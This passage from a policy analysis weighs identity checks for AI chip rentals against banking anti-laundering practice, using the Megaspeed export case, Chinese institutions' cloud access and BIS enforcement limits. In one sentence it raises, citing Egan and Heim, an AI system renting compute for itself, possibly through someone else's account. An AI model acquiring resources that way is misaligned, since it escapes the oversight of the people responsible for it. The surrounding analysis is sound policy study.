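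Compute providers have the same problem. If a Delaware company with a hidden Chinese owner wants to rent 1,000 chips, the provider must rely on the company's own papers, state records that often omit owners, and whatever the provider's own investigators can find. Congress could restore the register, but millions of ordinary businesses would again have to file so that banks and providers could find a few dishonest ones.

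### What carries over to computing

Computing has an important advantage over banking because far fewer customers would need checking. The world had roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If customers had rented all of them in blocks of 759, just above the remote access rule's threshold, there would have been about 26,000 customers. The real number was certainly far lower, because the largest companies use much larger blocks. Reviewing a few thousand large customers by hand is expensive but possible, whereas American banks have hundreds of millions of accounts.

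A purchase of this size is also easy to notice, because the buyer needs millions of dollars and the provider needs a building with enough power. A developer that wants to train a leading model quickly has to bring thousands of chips together, whereas a launderer can split money into ordinary-looking payments.

Providers should be less likely than banks to drop a large customer without investigating, because each contract is worth more. The six-month contract for 1,000 H100s in the earlier example was worth $8.8 million, so the provider could easily afford a $15,700 investigation. It has less reason to investigate an unknown start-up that wants eight chips, and if a rule covered such customers, providers could turn them away instead.

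Computing lacks some of what makes identity checks useful in banking. A transfer between two banks leaves a record at both, so investigators can follow the money from one account to the next. A rental of computing power leaves a record only with the companies that supplied it. If a customer switches providers, both providers may be unaware of the move.

Providers also have little experience recognizing suspicious use. Banks have studied thousands of laundering cases, but no comparable collection of dangerous training runs exists, and an unusual pattern on a cluster may simply be a new research method. For now, a provider can tell whether an address is false or a business plan is implausible more reliably than it can tell whether the work on its chips is suspicious.

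Late detection is also a bigger problem in computing than in banking. Police can sometimes freeze laundered money years after the crime, but they can't recover computing power that a customer has already used, and a model trained with it is easy to copy.

### Megaspeed

The largest documented case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought and rented out Nvidia hardware. Investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export law.

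Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 covering about $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. That total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so not all of it represents completed sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The records don't show that any hardware reached China, or who used the computing power.

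Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, was a frequent customer. Two entries from March 2025 list $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the systems were those racks, the entries cover about 76,000 Blackwell chips, five times as many as in the Japanese cluster that Tencent used. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead.

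Apex was openly part of Alibaba, so even a basic identity check would have revealed the connection. But before November 2026, Megaspeed would usually not have had to refuse Apex as a customer, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully. The Apex contracts are therefore poor evidence that identity checks fail. They show how much business can continue despite a check when no rule bars the customer.

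The possible diversion of hardware is a separate question. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* alleges that ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former head helped produce chip sales to China worth at least $7.5 billion. No court has ruled on the allegation.

#### Who Megaspeed was

Some facts about Megaspeed resemble the warning signs that BIS published for chip sellers. Its parent company, Swiftdata, lists an address occupied by an interior design firm, according to Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed registered affiliates in several countries with a 29-year-old who gave a newsagent's shop in regional Australia as his address.

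A supplier would have noticed less at the time than it may seem now. Swiftdata moved to that address only in April 2026, from an ordinary office building. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates Megaspeed's incorporation to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, so BIS's test for companies formed after the 2022 controls would not have flagged it. A supplier would have learned more by asking who was paying for billions of dollars of servers and where the servers would run.

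The company's structure made those questions harder to answer. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to its 2024 accounts (cited in Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). A supplier dealing with one subsidiary might know little about the others, although this structure is not suspicious in itself for a company with data centers in several countries.

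#### Two investigations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department begins investigating Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins its own investigation |
| March 2025 | Megaspeed records the two large Apex entries |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS inspects the company |
| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence against the former chief executive, Alice Huang |
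| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List |

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list within about a month of the request for records, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia says its policy is to follow the government's lists of sanctioned and prohibited companies, according to a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Screening against those lists would not have flagged Megaspeed, which wasn't on the Entity List until 17 months later. The investigator's request therefore seems to have had more effect than routine screening.

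BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state in the rule that diversion, the central allegation, had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one.

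Singapore investigated false declarations about server purchases. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they were then sent elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says police couldn't tell this from the companies' own declarations and needed records from other countries. It also says that Supermicro, an American server maker, gave limited cooperation.

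The two governments were slow to share even basic information. According to the ministry, Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected the company. By then Singapore had been investigating for four months and the United States for at least six.

Both investigations continue. Singapore police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They warned her and barred her from returning. The six other people under investigation have been outside Singapore since the investigation began. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count would help settle whether hardware is missing, but it wouldn't show who had used the chips remotely.

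### State-linked Chinese institutions

At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services, according to Tan. Reuters first reported this in August 2024 after reviewing Chinese tender documents. Shenzhen University, one of the eleven, used an intermediary to get its Amazon account.

The university spent about 200,000 yuan, or $28,000. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would rent eight H100s for 73 days. The remote access rule would not require a licence for such a small rental, even abroad. A general identification rule without a threshold could cover it, but the American company would also need to learn the name of its reseller's customer.

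The eleven cases don't show how common the practice is or how often providers turned such customers away. Reporters could find these entities because they published tenders. The count would leave out institutions that bought access privately, and it may include some that never received the service.

### Four kinds of weakness

Hidden ownership is the weakness in identity checks that banks know best. Providers can counter it by tracing owners through independent records, confirming that the business exists, and repeating the check when ownership changes. Repeat checks matter in this market because, as Tan notes, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Checking a large customer mainly takes professional time and slows the sale. A public register of owners would make checks cheaper for providers but would shift much of the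 cost to the companies that have to file.

When a sale goes through resellers, the duty to identify the end user has to pass down the chain, with audits to confirm that each reseller keeps proper records. Resellers will object to revealing their customers to a supplier that could take their business. Sending the names of large end users directly to the government would protect the resellers' business, but it would give the government more information about private contracts.

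If customers split purchases among providers, someone has to add them up. Since 2001, banks have had legal protection for sharing information about suspected money laundering with one another, and FinCEN can ask thousands of institutions to search their records for a name. Cloud companies have no equivalent system. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate on this and asked for government guidance on doing so without breaking antitrust law. A shared record limited to large rentals would be fairly small, but it would contain valuable trade secrets, and Congress might have to amend the Stored Communications Act before providers could contribute to it.

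The hardest weakness to fix is a jurisdiction that won't cooperate. The United States can make chip shipments conditional on inspections and access to records, as it has done with two Gulf companies. This delays honest local businesses along with dishonest ones, and it works only while the country needs more American chips. The United States may also fail to cooperate at times. Singapore says American agencies gave it little help in getting information from Supermicro.

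### Can BIS enforce the rules?

Bank regulators employ examiners who visit banks regularly. BIS has no comparable programme for cloud companies, and the remote access rule gives it a large new group of foreign companies to oversee.

According to Tan, GAO's assessments found that BIS was already stretched by checking hardware exports. BIS's budget was about $191 million in 2025, and Megaspeed's recorded contracts alone were worth about 70 times that. Congress has since increased the budget. In mid-2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. If that officer had spent a week on each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects, the work would have taken more than two years.

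Inspections are also limited because an officer can count the servers in a building but can't tell from that who logged in to them last month. Enforcing the remote access rule requires customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, which a foreign operator may be unwilling or legally unable to hand over. BIS's strongest response is to refuse future licences, which matters a great deal to a company that is still expanding but much less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

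The US government gives a more positive account of its results. The Department of Justice counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, and reports an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. It doesn't give the figures behind the increase. BIS fined one company, Seagate, $300 million in 2023, so an eighteen-fold rise in total penalties would mean at least $5.4 billion. The comparison may use another measure, such as the average penalty, and it is weak evidence of how many violations BIS catches.

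BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $17.6 million for the $8.8 million rental. If the provider expected a 30 percent profit, or about $2.6 million, the expected fine would exceed the profit only if the chance of paying the maximum were above 15 percent. The threat of prison or of being put on the Entity List adds to the deterrent, especially for a company that depends on Nvidia. But a shell company set up for one deal has little to lose from being fined or listed.

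Singapore's prosecutions are some evidence that investigators can recover money as well as punish people. By July 2026, police had charged four people and four companies over server purchases and related offences, and had seized or frozen more than $56 million of assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). If that figure is in Singapore dollars, it is about US$45 million, or a ninth of the US$390 million in server sales in the case. That is a much larger share than banks' checks usually help to recover, though a court may still return some of the assets.

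### Which users would checks stop?

Checks are most likely to stop a restricted company that asks for a large cluster under its own name. Apex is a good example, because its parent was known and its orders were far above any plausible threshold. The remote access rule now requires a licence for such rentals abroad, so a provider that values its supply of chips has a strong reason to refuse the customer or apply for a licence.

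Checks may also stop careless fraudsters and customers who need an anonymous account immediately. Egan and Heim mention the less familiar case of an AI system that tries to rent computing power for itself. A provider that requires customers to be real, accountable people or companies would make this harder, although the system could still use someone else's account.

Identity checks are more likely to delay a well-funded company that hides behind other firms than to make it give up. The company has to find a new front, persuade a provider and keep its story consistent as it asks for more chips. A delay of several months can matter to a developer trying to train a leading model. Large orders also leave payment records, contracts and witnesses, which may help investigators even if the original check fails.

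Checks will probably miss most small users. The remote access rule doesn't cover rentals the size of Shenzhen University's, and lowering the threshold enough to catch them would produce huge numbers of reports about harmless customers, as happened in banking. A developer that owns its chips has no provider to check it. An identity check also wouldn't flag a respected company that later trains a dangerous model.

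Users are hardest to stop when their provider is helping them. Customer checks rely on the provider to ask questions and act on the answers, so a dishonest provider can just fill in the forms. Catching such a provider takes evidence from suppliers, banks, inspectors or employees. In the Megaspeed case, two governments have been gathering that evidence for almost two years or more and have not yet charged the company.
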